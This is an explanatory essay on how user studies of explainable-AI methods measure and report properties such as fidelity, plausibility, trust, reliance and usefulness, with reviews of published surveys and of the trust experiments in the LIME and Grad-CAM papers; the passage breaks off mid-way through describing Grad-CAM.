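# Reporting standards for user studies of explanation methods

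## What a user study of an explanation can measure

An explanation method produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output. The account may be a heatmap over an image, a rule, a set of similar examples or a passage of text. Research on these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI, and it exists because many modern models compute their outputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model itself. Some researchers test their methods with user studies, in which they show participants explanations and record their answers, actions or opinions.

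User studies of explanations can measure very different things, so readers of a paper that reports a "better" explanation may not know in what respect it is better. A reporting standard, meaning a list of facts that every paper of a given kind must state, could solve this problem. It would first need a clear list of what these studies can measure.

*Two4Two* (2021) uses a dataset of computer-generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal. A small image classifier trained on these pictures can use the position of the arms to tell the kinds apart, but the dataset is deliberately biased so that an animal's colour and rotation also help to predict the label. Suppose a participant sees one picture, the model's label and a saliency map produced by an explanation method. The map is a heatmap of the parts of the input that supposedly influenced the model, and it shows red over the arms.

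### Seven properties and how studies get at them

| Property | Definition | Typical question or task for the animal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How accurately the explanation reflects what drove the model's output; also called faithfulness or correctness | None that a participant can answer by looking; researchers alter the marked pixels and check whether the output changes |
| Plausibility | How convincing the explanation seems to a person, faithful or not | "How convincing is this heatmap?" |
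| Comprehensibility | How far people can understand the model from the explanation | "Which label will the model give this new picture?" or "Do you understand how the model works?" |
| Trust | A person's attitude that they can depend on the system | "Are you confident in this classifier?" |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output | The participant labels a picture, sees the model's label and may change her answer |
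| Usefulness | How far the explanation helps people do a task better | Find out whether the model uses colour, with or without the heatmap |
| Satisfaction | How content users say they are with the explanation | "Are you satisfied with this explanation?" |

The names in the left column are not universal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses "utility" for usefulness, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists the many other names for fidelity in a long footnote. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, some writers use "fidelity" more narrowly to mean only how often its outputs match those of the original model. A tree could match well and still compute its outputs differently from the original.

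Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with the evidence people would choose themselves. In language tasks, annotators highlight the words they consider relevant to a decision, and a method scores well if its highlights agree with theirs. A heatmap over the arms would score well with people who tell the animals apart by their arms.

A study can measure reported comprehensibility by asking participants whether they understand, or demonstrated comprehensibility by testing them. The usual test is forward simulation. Participants receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*). For example, if a classifier mislabels an animal because of its colour, participants should predict the incorrect label.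 In a related task, counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different one.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran forward simulation with 200 participants. Each participant saw time-series plots with a highlighted region and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign Class A or Class B. Participants learned the AI's answer after each prediction in 20 training trials, and their score was the share of correct predictions in 20 test trials without this feedback. The researchers chose artificial time series so that participants could not rely on visual intuition or domain knowledge. With photographs, a participant can often predict an accurate model's label just by recognising the object, so the score depends little on the explanation.

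The difficulty of the items also affects what a study can measure. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, discuss an experiment by their own group in which participants predicted an AI's next action at 14 decision points, choosing from four options each time. Nearly everybody predicted correctly at one point, including the people who had no explanation, and almost nobody did at another, so neither point could distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

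Trust and reliance are different kinds of thing. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, follow a 2004 definition by John Lee and Katrina See, on which trust is an attitude: the expectation, under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help a person reach their goals. Questionnaires suit attitudes. The trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), for instance, asks users how far they agree that the tool works well and that they are wary of it. Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it. They count how often participants adopt the system's answer or, for numerical estimates, compute the weight of advice:

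$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{system's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first values a flat at 200,000, sees the system's figure of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the system's figure. How much people say they trust a system can differ from how much they follow it, since workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect whether they follow it. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists several studies in which questionnaire answers did not match behaviour.

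A participant who adopts every output adopts the wrong ones too, so high reliance is not good in itself. To measure usefulness, researchers need a task with better and worse outcomes and a group that works without the explanation. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) makes this comparison, testing whether explanation methods help people discover a model's biases better than looking at inputs next to outputs.

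Satisfaction is in practice a mixture of properties. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, which is close to reported comprehensibility. The scale in the 2023 journal version is broader. It includes items on whether users know how the tool works, whether the explanation is useful to their goals, and whether it shows how accurate the tool is. A single total from the scale therefore combines what users report about several properties.

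### One question, several properties

A property is the quality that a study is meant to evaluate. A measure is the concrete question, task or score that stands in for it. Researchers easily confuse the two because only the measure comes with a number.

Participants can interpret the question "Is this a good explanation?" in different ways. Suppose that fifty people see a heatmap with the arms in red and rate it on a five-point scale, giving an average of 4.1. One participant chose 4 because she would have looked at the arms herself, which is a judgement of plausibility. Another felt that he now understood the classifier, a third was reassured that the system showed its workings, a fourth thought the heatmap would help her catch mistakes, and a fifth liked how it looked. Any mixture of these reasons could produce the same average, so one researcher could report it as trust and another as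 comprehensibility. Forced choice, in the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, has the same problem, because participants pick the higher-quality of two explanations and must decide for themselves what "quality" means.

The reverse confusion also occurs, when studies use one property's name for several measures. Scharowski and colleagues give two examples from 2019. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and found that heatmaps and example-based explanations raised it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey scale, and found that the explanation interface did not change it. These results can both be true, despite appearing to conflict, because the first is about reliance and the second is about trust.

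Forward simulation can be interpreted in two ways. Baer and colleagues use it to measure understanding. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as a way to assess fidelity. When a heatmap cannot make predictions of its own, people make predictions from it, and researchers check whether those predictions match the model's. A low score then has at least two possible causes, which cannot be told apart from the score alone. The heatmap may misrepresent the model, or it may represent the model well in a form that people cannot use.

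What the property belongs to also matters. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), a review of 73 papers, distinguishes 30 properties that user studies evaluated. Several come in pairs, because both an explanation and the system it explains can be understandable, trustworthy, useful or satisfying. A participant may fully understand a heatmap, knowing that the red part is what counts, and still not understand the classifier.

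### Why a rating cannot establish fidelity

Participants are less able to judge fidelity than any other property on the list because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model would not need the explanation.

Imagine two classifiers. One labels animals by arm position and the other by colour, and for this particular picture both output the same label. Imagine also an explanation method that puts red over the arms in both cases, as a crude limb detector would. The participant sees the same picture, the same label and the same heatmap whichever classifier is behind them, so her rating cannot differ except by chance. Yet the heatmap is right about the first classifier and wrong about the second. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output, *e* for the explanation and *f* for the model:

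$$\text{rating} = r(x, y, e) \qquad \text{fidelity} = F(f, x, e)$$

The rating *r* depends on the model *f* only through the output *y*. It also depends on plausibility, which is how well the heatmap fits the participant's own idea of how to tell these animals apart. Adding participants would make the average of *r* more precise but would give no further information about *F*.

People can even rate an explanation lower because it is faithful. An accurate account of the colour-based classifier would look wrong to anyone who knows that the arms are the proper clue. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to evaluations that use human-provided labels as the standard of correctness, for a similar reason. People's beliefs about what the model should do affect the score, although a method ought to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They give the example of a judge who reads a prediction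 that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

The argument applies most strictly when a participant judges a single picture in isolation. A participant who has already seen two hundred labelled pictures knows something about *f*, and she may notice that the label changes with the colour while the heatmap stays on the arms. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness has no exception for this case. Still, she is checking by eye what researchers can check systematically by altering the input and observing the output, and a rating scale records her finding poorly.

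A study that measures users' performance instead of their opinions can show that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the content words more convincing, accept those outputs, become suspicious of the others and do better at their task. The explanations are useful even though, by design, the highlighted text has nothing to do with the model's decisions. This case is extreme, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right would produce some of the same gain.

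### What a known ground truth adds

A user study can provide evidence about an explanation's fidelity if the researchers know, independently of the participants, what determines the model's outputs. They can then check participants' beliefs about the model against those facts.

One way to measure understanding is to control which features in the data are relevant, so that researchers know the correct answers. In the *Two4Two* study, 30 participants saw a simple explanation based on examples and then said which features the model was using. Of these participants, 83% correctly said it used arm position, 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. For the irrelevant features, 90% correctly rejected posture and 83% background. Because each answer is right or wrong, these percentages are much more informative than an average rating. They measure how well people understood the model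 when given that explanation, and they provide a baseline for later methods.

Studies that plant a pattern in the training data give less direct evidence about fidelity. A heatmap marks locations, and an animal's colour and shape occupy the same location, so people could be unable to tell from a faithful heatmap which of the two mattered. The model also may not learn the planted pattern. Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy on synthetic data does not guarantee that the model relies on the intended features. Researchers therefore have to check the trained model as well, for example by recolouring the animals and seeing whether the model's labels change.

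Baer and colleagues avoided this by simulating both the data and the classifier. They knew exactly which stretch of each time series determined the class, and they drew heatmaps that overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Fidelity was the treatment, so they set it themselves and observed its effect on forward simulation rather than asking participants to judge it. Because they tested no real explanation method, the experiment can show how much fidelity matters to people but not how faithful any existing method is.

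Researchers mostly evaluate existing methods with functional metrics, which are scores computed without participants. Some measure how far the model's output shifts when the features an explanation ranks highest are deleted or altered. Others measure how much the explanation overlaps with a region known to matter. Baer and colleagues note that the two kinds of metric can give conflicting results for the same explanation. A fidelity score therefore rests on its own assumptions, and researchers need to name the metric they used just as they would name a questionnaire.

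A good score on another property also doesn't imply fidelity. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested image models in a controlled setting with a known shortcut, and found that one training objective could make models more robust to changes in the shortcut while lowering the fidelity score of their explanations. Nor would a high fidelity score show that a model relies on the right evidence, since an explanation can accurately show that the colour-based classifier relies on colour.

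### Levels of evaluation and the chain from goodness to performance

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed one of two early frameworks for organizing these evaluations. It sorts them by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with the system, and a good baseline is how much human-written explanations would have helped them. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Forced choice and forward simulation are examples. Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants and uses a formal property as a proxy, such as how few features a model contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

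An evaluation's level does not specify which property it measures. A paper can accurately call its evaluation human-grounded without specifying whether participants rated how convincing a heatmap looked or predicted what the model would do. The levels are also not interchangeable. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the connections between them as open problems: which proxies suit which applications, what a simplified task must preserve of the real one, and which factors matter in characterising a proxy for explanation quality. They propose to investigate these problems by filling in a large table, with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells, but concede that every cell would need an expensive experiment in a real application.

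Hoffman and colleagues order the measures along a causal chain. The first is the goodness of an explanation, which researchers other than its designers judge from a checklist, outside any context of use. The second is satisfaction, which users report after working with the system. Dodge and Burnett summarise the differences between the two as context, judge and timing. Good and satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, or understanding, of how the system works. A good mental model then leads to better performance and to appropriate trust, which includes distrust where it is warranted.

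Hoffman and colleagues introduce this chain with the words "by hypothesis", which apply to every link. Users may find a clear and precise explanation unsatisfying because it does not answer their question. They may be satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or wrong, as *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges. Understanding the system may not improve their performance, and they may perform better without understanding it. The 2023 article describes the diagram as "deficient" as a psychological model and calls for tests of the common assumption that a measure of performance also measures the user's mental model. Experiments have since tested several of the links.

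No stage in the chain is devoted to fidelity, which is whether the explanation matches what the model did. The goodness checklist in the 2023 article has seven items, including detail, completeness and whether the explanation conveys how reliable the software is, but none covers fidelity. A heatmap that marks the arms in red could pass the checklist and satisfy users even if the classifier relied on colour. Researchers would find the error at the third stage at the earliest, and only if they compared the users' mental models with a correct account of the classifier.

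## How often papers say which property they tested

Readers can tell which property a study tested only if its authors name it or describe their questions and tasks in enough detail to infer it. Reviewers have published many percentages about flaws in how explanation methods are evaluated. Few of these concern whether papers make the tested property clear, and the others are easy to mistake for evidence about it.

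Authors can fall short in three ways. They can claim that a method makes a model understandable without showing an explanation to any participant. They can run a user study without naming or defining the property it tests. They can also leave out other facts, such as how many people took part. A paper may have any one of these faults without the others. For example, authors could report 200 participants, print every screen and test their results for statistical significance, but ask participants only "Which explanation is better?" Despite the thorough reporting, readers would not know what the participants had judged.

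Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) found several of these faults while selecting studies for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. After screening, they examined 274 healthcare papers closely. They rejected 84 because there was no user study, 19 because the description of the study lacked details they needed, and 39 because the explanation had not been evaluated. They excluded another 50 for other reasons, such as a simulated AI or participants without relevant knowledge, which left 82. Evaluating the explanation matters because, if doctors rate only the whole system, a good rating does not show that the explanation contributed anything. The 84 rejections show that a quick look at a paper is a poor way to find out whether it has a user study. They can't be used to estimate how common user studies are in healthcare, because the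 reviewers had already screened for papers that seemed to contain one.

### Papers without a user study

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted these tests in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints, for terms such as "XAI" and "explainable AI", and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. Three people scored each of the 253 and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a test of the method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

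The abstracts of the 109 papers mentioned something like human evaluation, yet some authors considered their method explainable by design and saw no need for a test. Some proposed an evaluation framework but never tried it on anyone. Others compared explanations with labels that people had provided, which can measure plausibility, but no one looks at the explanations.

The 0.7% figure is much less reliable than the count of 128, because it treats all 18,001 papers that the narrower search missed as papers without a user study. That search required "human", "user" or "end-user" to come just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list. It would therefore have missed an abstract announcing "a user study with 200 participants" unless the abstract also used one of the listed phrases. It would also have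 missed any paper that described its study only in the main text.

Other reviewers have found far more user studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covers 220 papers with user studies from January 2012 to July 2022, 84 of them from 2021. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, nearly five times the published figure. Suh and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, noting that even if their search had missed nine out of ten user studies, the true share would be only about 7%.

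The total of 18,254 is also a doubtful denominator. A paper that mentions "transparent AI" in its abstract may not propose any explanation method. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work uses explanations for scientific discovery, where specialists can check the discovered principle directly and a broad user study is probably unnecessary. They tried to correct for irrelevant papers by assuming that these were as common in the whole set as among the 253, and still got about 0.7%. But the 253 were selected for mentioning tests with people, so there is little reason to expect the same proportion in the whole set. Both problems push the percentage down, so I would treat it as a lower bound.

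Reviewers who read the papers themselves found higher shares. Nauta and colleagues identified 312 papers from 2014 to 2020, 22% of which reported user studies, according to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024). Suh and colleagues cite the same review and say that the papers came from leading AI conferences and that one in three relied exclusively on anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that look sensible.

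Even among papers on one type of explanation, user studies test different things. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), a review, found user studies in 36 of 117 papers on them. Many of those studies compared counterfactuals in general with no explanation, rather than testing a particular method. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on users, and only 7 compared it with another method in a user study.

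Suh and colleagues also cite two small reviews, by Miller and colleagues and by Wells and Bednarz. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites two more, by Adadi and by Anjomshoae and their colleagues.

| Review | Papers examined | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a keyword search | 0.7% |
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 0% |
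| Adadi and colleagues | A general literature review | 5% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 from 2014 to 2020 | 22% |
| *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* | 117 on counterfactual explanations | 31% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on explainable reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | A literature review | At least 59%, mostly informal |

The figures vary so widely because the reviewers chose their papers differently and did not all count the same thing. Anjomshoae and colleagues found no evaluation in 32% of their papers, but they counted informal user studies, which appeared in 59%. In all the other samples, most papers had no user study. That is a serious gap for a field that aims to make models understandable to people, but the figures don't show whether researchers who ran user studies said which property they tested.

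### User studies that leave the property unstated

There seems to be no direct count of how many user studies of explanations name and define the property they test. One may exist under another term, since researchers also call properties "constructs", "criteria" or "desiderata". Researchers reviewing text-generation papers have counted how often those papers leave their criteria undefined. For explanations, the closest evidence comes from critiques that give examples and surveys that counted something related.

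The closest figure comes from Anjomshoae and colleagues, who found that only 9% of papers had thorough evaluations with well-defined metrics. But a paper can define its metric well without saying which property it tested, as with the question "Is this a good explanation?"

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make the criticism most directly in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, where they write that popular ways of evaluating explanations with people "under-specify the criteria". Their example is a 2020 study by Jeyakumar and colleagues, who asked participants which explanation was better without giving them a goal to judge by. Liao and colleagues argue that the answer should depend on the goal. An engineer looking for a bug needs an explanation that is faithful to the model, whereas a layperson using the system to make a decision may accept a less faithful one if it is shorter.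 This is a good argument for naming the property, but one example cannot show how often authors fail to name it.

Suh and colleagues report similar questions in many of the 128 papers they scored. The evaluation amounted to asking participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was clearly worse. Some of the worse explanations contained grammatical errors or logical flaws, so participants could choose the better-written text without learning anything about the model. Suh and colleagues do not give a count, but they read all 128 papers, so their report is stronger evidence than a single example.

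Some authors name a property but do not test it. In *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers from 2015 to 2019 on human-computer interaction, recommender systems and visualisation. They separated 21 studies that compared conditions from 35 application papers, in which researchers present a system and typically demonstrate it on a dataset. Many of the application papers mention a property such as trustworthiness as a design goal, but the authors rarely evaluated it in their user tests or case studies. Readers who see "trustworthy" in the introduction and a user study near the end may reasonably assume that the study tested trust. Sperrle and colleagues excluded papers that covered relatively few of the aspects they were interested in, so their sample cannot show how often authors in general leave a named property untested.

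In 15 of their 21 comparative studies, researchers measured how trustworthy participants found the model. Of the 17 that included explanations, only 3 measured how trustworthy participants found the explanation. Researchers who report measuring trust therefore need to say whether they mean trust in the model or in the explanation. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* also warns against confusing a user's trust in the system during a single interaction with their general attitude to AI, since an explanation may change the first without changing the second.

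Authors can also be vague about behaviour. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a study that measured trust both by how many decisions participants switched to match the AI's prediction and by how many of their decisions agreed with it. Suppose a participant already agrees with the AI on 70 of 100 cases before she sees its answers, and then switches on 6 more. Her agreement is 76%, which looks like heavy reliance, although the AI changed only six of her decisions. Most of the studies in that survey measured trust with questionnaires. An author who writes only that "trust increased" could mean any of these results.

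*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025), which seems the most relevant survey from its abstract, reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. The body of the paper describes the wording of the questions as generally precise, although the abstract criticises it as imprecise, so the survey is less relevant than it seems. It mostly criticises repetition, because some researchers asked two to four questions about the same property. Repetition is not necessarily a fault, since several questions about one attitude can give a more reliable score than one.

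One of their examples does show a property going missing, though not in the way they describe. Participants in one study rated the statements "The predicted result is reasonable" and "The explanation of the prediction is clear and reasonable". Babakov and colleagues class both as questions about clinical relevance and consider them nearly redundant. But the first is about the model's output, and a doctor could agree with it without looking at the explanation. The second covers two properties of the explanation, comprehensibility ("clear") and something closer to plausibility ("reasonable"), so a doctor who found the explanation clear but medically absurd would have no good way to answer.

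Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a survey in which a language model helped to classify explainability papers at three large machine-learning conferences. Most accepted papers proposed new methods, and very few were about applications, evaluations or definitions. This suggests that authors have few agreed definitions to borrow, but it does not show how many supplied their own.

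### How reviewers sorted studies by property

There is no direct count of how often papers say which property they tested. Several reviews sort user studies by property, but the best-known categories are based on the measures used rather than on what authors said they were measuring.

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) searched five years of papers from nine conferences on AI and human-computer interaction and kept the 97 in which researchers had tested explanations or explainable models on people. They divided the studies into four categories based on the dependent variables, the outcomes that the researchers recorded: trust, understanding, usability, and the performance of people and AI working together. They classified a study with a forward simulation task under understanding because of the task, whatever term its authors had used.

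This method lets reviewers classify a study even if its authors never named a property. Rong and colleagues could therefore sort all 97 papers, but we can't infer from this how many had stated what they were testing. Rong and colleagues found the distinction intuitive because each measure usually fit only one category. However, other researchers may use the same task as evidence of fidelity, as in the case of forward simulation.

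The categories also do not match the properties one to one. The trust category covers both questionnaires and observed agreement with the AI, which is reliance. The usability category includes satisfaction, workload, helpfulness and ease of use, as well as 15 studies of whether explanations help people detect undesired behaviour in a model. Those 15 studies are about usefulness, as are the studies of joint performance, which have their own category. No category covers fidelity.

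Rong and colleagues separately list 22 studies that asked participants how well they understood and 25 that tested their understanding. Only 9 studies appear in both lists, so 13 relied on self-report alone. Any of these studies could truthfully claim "improved understanding" in its abstract, and a reader would need the methods section to find out which kind it measured.

Babakov and colleagues similarly sorted individual questions into eleven groups, such as trust, usefulness and satisfaction, which they based partly on the questions they found. In 21 papers, every question fitted one of the groups. Most papers covered one to three properties, most often usefulness and human-AI performance, with 14 papers each. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues used a coding scheme from an earlier framework and added codes as they read. In each case, the reviewers judged which labels applied.

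Sperrle and colleagues instead recorded concepts as each study's authors presented them and did not try to resolve conflicts or overlaps between definitions. Their results therefore preserve the original vocabulary, but two studies that meant different things by "trustworthiness" appear in the same column.

For a direct count, reviewers would have to record the name and any definition the authors gave the property, and separately judge what the measure could capture. They could then report how many studies didn't name the property, how many named it without defining it, and how many gave a definition that didn't fit the measure. Existing reviews merge these cases, either by replacing the authors' words or by accepting them as they stand.

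### User studies that omit other details

The evidence is much better for ordinary reporting problems, because it is easier to check whether a paper gives the number of participants than whether it defines trust. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers they examined did not report the number of participants, and another 3 gave only an approximate one. Many authors also did not disclose participants' expertise, education or relationship to the research team. That relationship matters because a colleague who helped to build a method may be more inclined than a stranger to call it good.

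The 42 medical papers give a more detailed picture. Babakov and colleagues report these figures:

| What the reviewers looked for | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| No direct discussion of whether participants were paid | 38 |
| Unclear whether the study took place online or in person | 29 |
| No statistical test of the results | 29 |
| Registration of the study plan in advance | 0 |
| Explanation interface clearly shown, usually by screenshots | 37 |

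Authors were thus fairly good at showing the explanation but poor at describing the conditions in which people saw it. The missing statistical tests matter most for the favourable results. Of the 21 papers that reported a positive effect, 15 had no test. With ten or fewer participants, as in most of these studies, a difference between two conditions can easily be due to chance.

Sample size is a problem in the wider literature too. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* summarises the findings on the 220 papers from 2012 to 2022. Most authors did not justify their sample size, most generalised beyond their sample, and none provided evidence that larger samples went with broader conclusions.

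Pičulin and colleagues examined the largest set, 607 papers with user studies. They conclude that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. This could mean that most studies lack all of these things or at least one of them. The reviewers also find that most studies do not closely reflect the methods' intended users and applications. Failure to name the property tested is not among the listed problems. The findings strongly support the case for better studies in general, but they are not evidence that authors leave the property unstated.

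The finding about baselines seems to conflict with an earlier review, *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018), which found that most study designs had a baseline group that received no explanation. The difference may be partly due to what the reviewers included. Mohseni et al. were discussing controlled experiments, which need a comparison, whereas many user studies only collect opinions about one system. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 assessed the explanation method on its own.

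"Baseline" also needs a definition. In 14 of the medical papers, researchers compared doctors who had the AI and its explanations with doctors who worked alone. If the first group did better, the AI's prediction could be the reason, and the explanation might have added nothing. To isolate the explanation's effect, the second group would have needed the prediction too. Only two papers in the survey's breakdown of results compared an AI with explanations to an AI without them. Even if the other papers reported every detail of their design, readers would still not know what the explanations contributed.

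When a paper doesn't name the property it tested, readers can often work it out from the exact question, as with the two statements about reasonable results. If such details are missing, identifying the property can be impossible. In 21 of the medical papers, the authors described the user study's interface only in words, and Babakov and colleagues could assign properties only where the papers gave clear questions. If a paper reports that "experts evaluated the explanations positively" but includes neither the question nor the property's name, readers cannot tell whether the experts understood the model, trusted it or just liked the heatmap.

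## Two early papers that both tested "trust"

Two of the best-known papers on explanation methods report tests of "trust", but the tests measured different things. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method of that name. Researchers still use both methods widely. Selvaraju and colleagues write that they evaluated theirs "in a manner similar to" LIME, so readers might expect the results to be comparable.

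### LIME and its two definitions of trust

LIME explains one output at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model. Suppose a classifier has labelled an internet post "Atheism". LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the explanation is

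$$\text{explanation}(f, x) = \arg\min_{g}\,\big[\,\text{error}_x(f, g) + \text{penalty}(g)\,\big]$$

Here *g* is a candidate simple model, and "arg min" picks the candidate with the smallest total. The error measures how badly *g* reproduces the outputs of *f* on the weighted copies. The penalty rules out any *g* that uses more than a fixed number of words. Users see the few remaining words and their weights. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

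Ribeiro and colleagues define trust in a prediction as trusting it "sufficiently to take some action based on it", and trust in a model as expecting it to behave reasonably once in use. Their human experiments concern only trust in a model.

"Why Should I Trust You?" tested trust in a prediction with a program that simulated the user. A random quarter of the words were labeled untrustworthy, and a prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated user had to reach the same verdict from LIME's linear model alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 91.8% to 96.7% across four kinds of classifier and two sets of product reviews. These are good scores, but they measure fidelity, which is how closely LIME's linear model matches the classifier's behavior.

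### LIME's three human experiments

In one experiment, participants chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The original classifier used words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the posts' headers and have nothing to do with religion. The second was trained on posts with many of these clues removed. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the original classifier was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%. On held-out newsgroup posts, the original scored higher, with 94.0% against 88.6%, so anyone who relied on the usual accuracy test would have chosen the worse classifier.

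The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation. They were asked to select "which algorithm will perform best in the real world" and say why. The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The researchers chose the posts either at random or with a procedure that looks for explanations covering many different important words. Workers did well in all four versions, and best with LIME and the posts chosen by the procedure.

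Ribeiro and colleagues describe the better classifier as the one "the user trusts more". But the workers never had to depend on either classifier, and nobody asked how confident they felt. Each answer was right or wrong, so the experiment measured usefulness, meaning how well the explanations helped people find the better model. Most workers said they had chosen the classifier that used more meaningful words. They were therefore judging how plausible each classifier's reasons were, which worked because the classifier with the more plausible reasons was also the better one. Every worker saw some kind of explanation, so the only baseline for having none is the 50% expected from guessing.

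Another experiment tested whether workers could repair the worse classifier. They saw ten posts with ten highlighted words each and marked the words that the classifier should stop using. Ten workers did this in the first round, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier for each of them. Five workers then cleaned each of those ten classifiers, producing 50, and five more cleaned each of the 50, producing 250. On average, accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know about these pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Over three rounds, workers removed about 200 words when the selection procedure chose the posts and 157 when the posts were random, and the selected posts also led to better classifiers.

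"Why Should I Trust You?" presents this as a way to make an untrustworthy classifier trustworthy. The result is strong evidence that the explanations were useful, because the outcome is the repaired classifier's accuracy rather than anybody's opinion. It is weaker evidence that LIME was necessary, because no group tried to clean the classifier without explanations, and people might also have spotted "Posting" and "Host" in a plain list of frequent words.

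The husky and wolf experiment is the only one of the three in which people were asked directly about trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The 27 participants, who all had a background in machine learning, saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

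Participants said whether they trusted the algorithm "to work well in the real world", why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photos with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent evaluators.

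The drop from 10 to 3 is a change in stated trust, while the rise from 12 to 25 is demonstrated comprehensibility, since the researchers knew what the classifier was using. The comprehensibility result is more convincing. There was no comparison group to test whether a second look at the photos could have helped some people notice the snow, but this seems unlikely to account for 13 more people. The trust result is harder to interpret because every participant judged a bad classifier, so explanations that made people suspicious of all classifiers would have scored just as well.

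### Grad-CAM's two human experiments

Grad-CAM produces saliency maps for convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. The last convolutional layer of such a network contains a set of grids called feature maps, which roughly show where in the picture different patterns occur. To explain the score *y* for a class *c*, Grad-CAM computes how much the score would change with a small increase in each cell of feature map *A*ᵏ. It averages these gradients over the *Z* cells to get a weight for the feature map, and then adds up the weighted maps:

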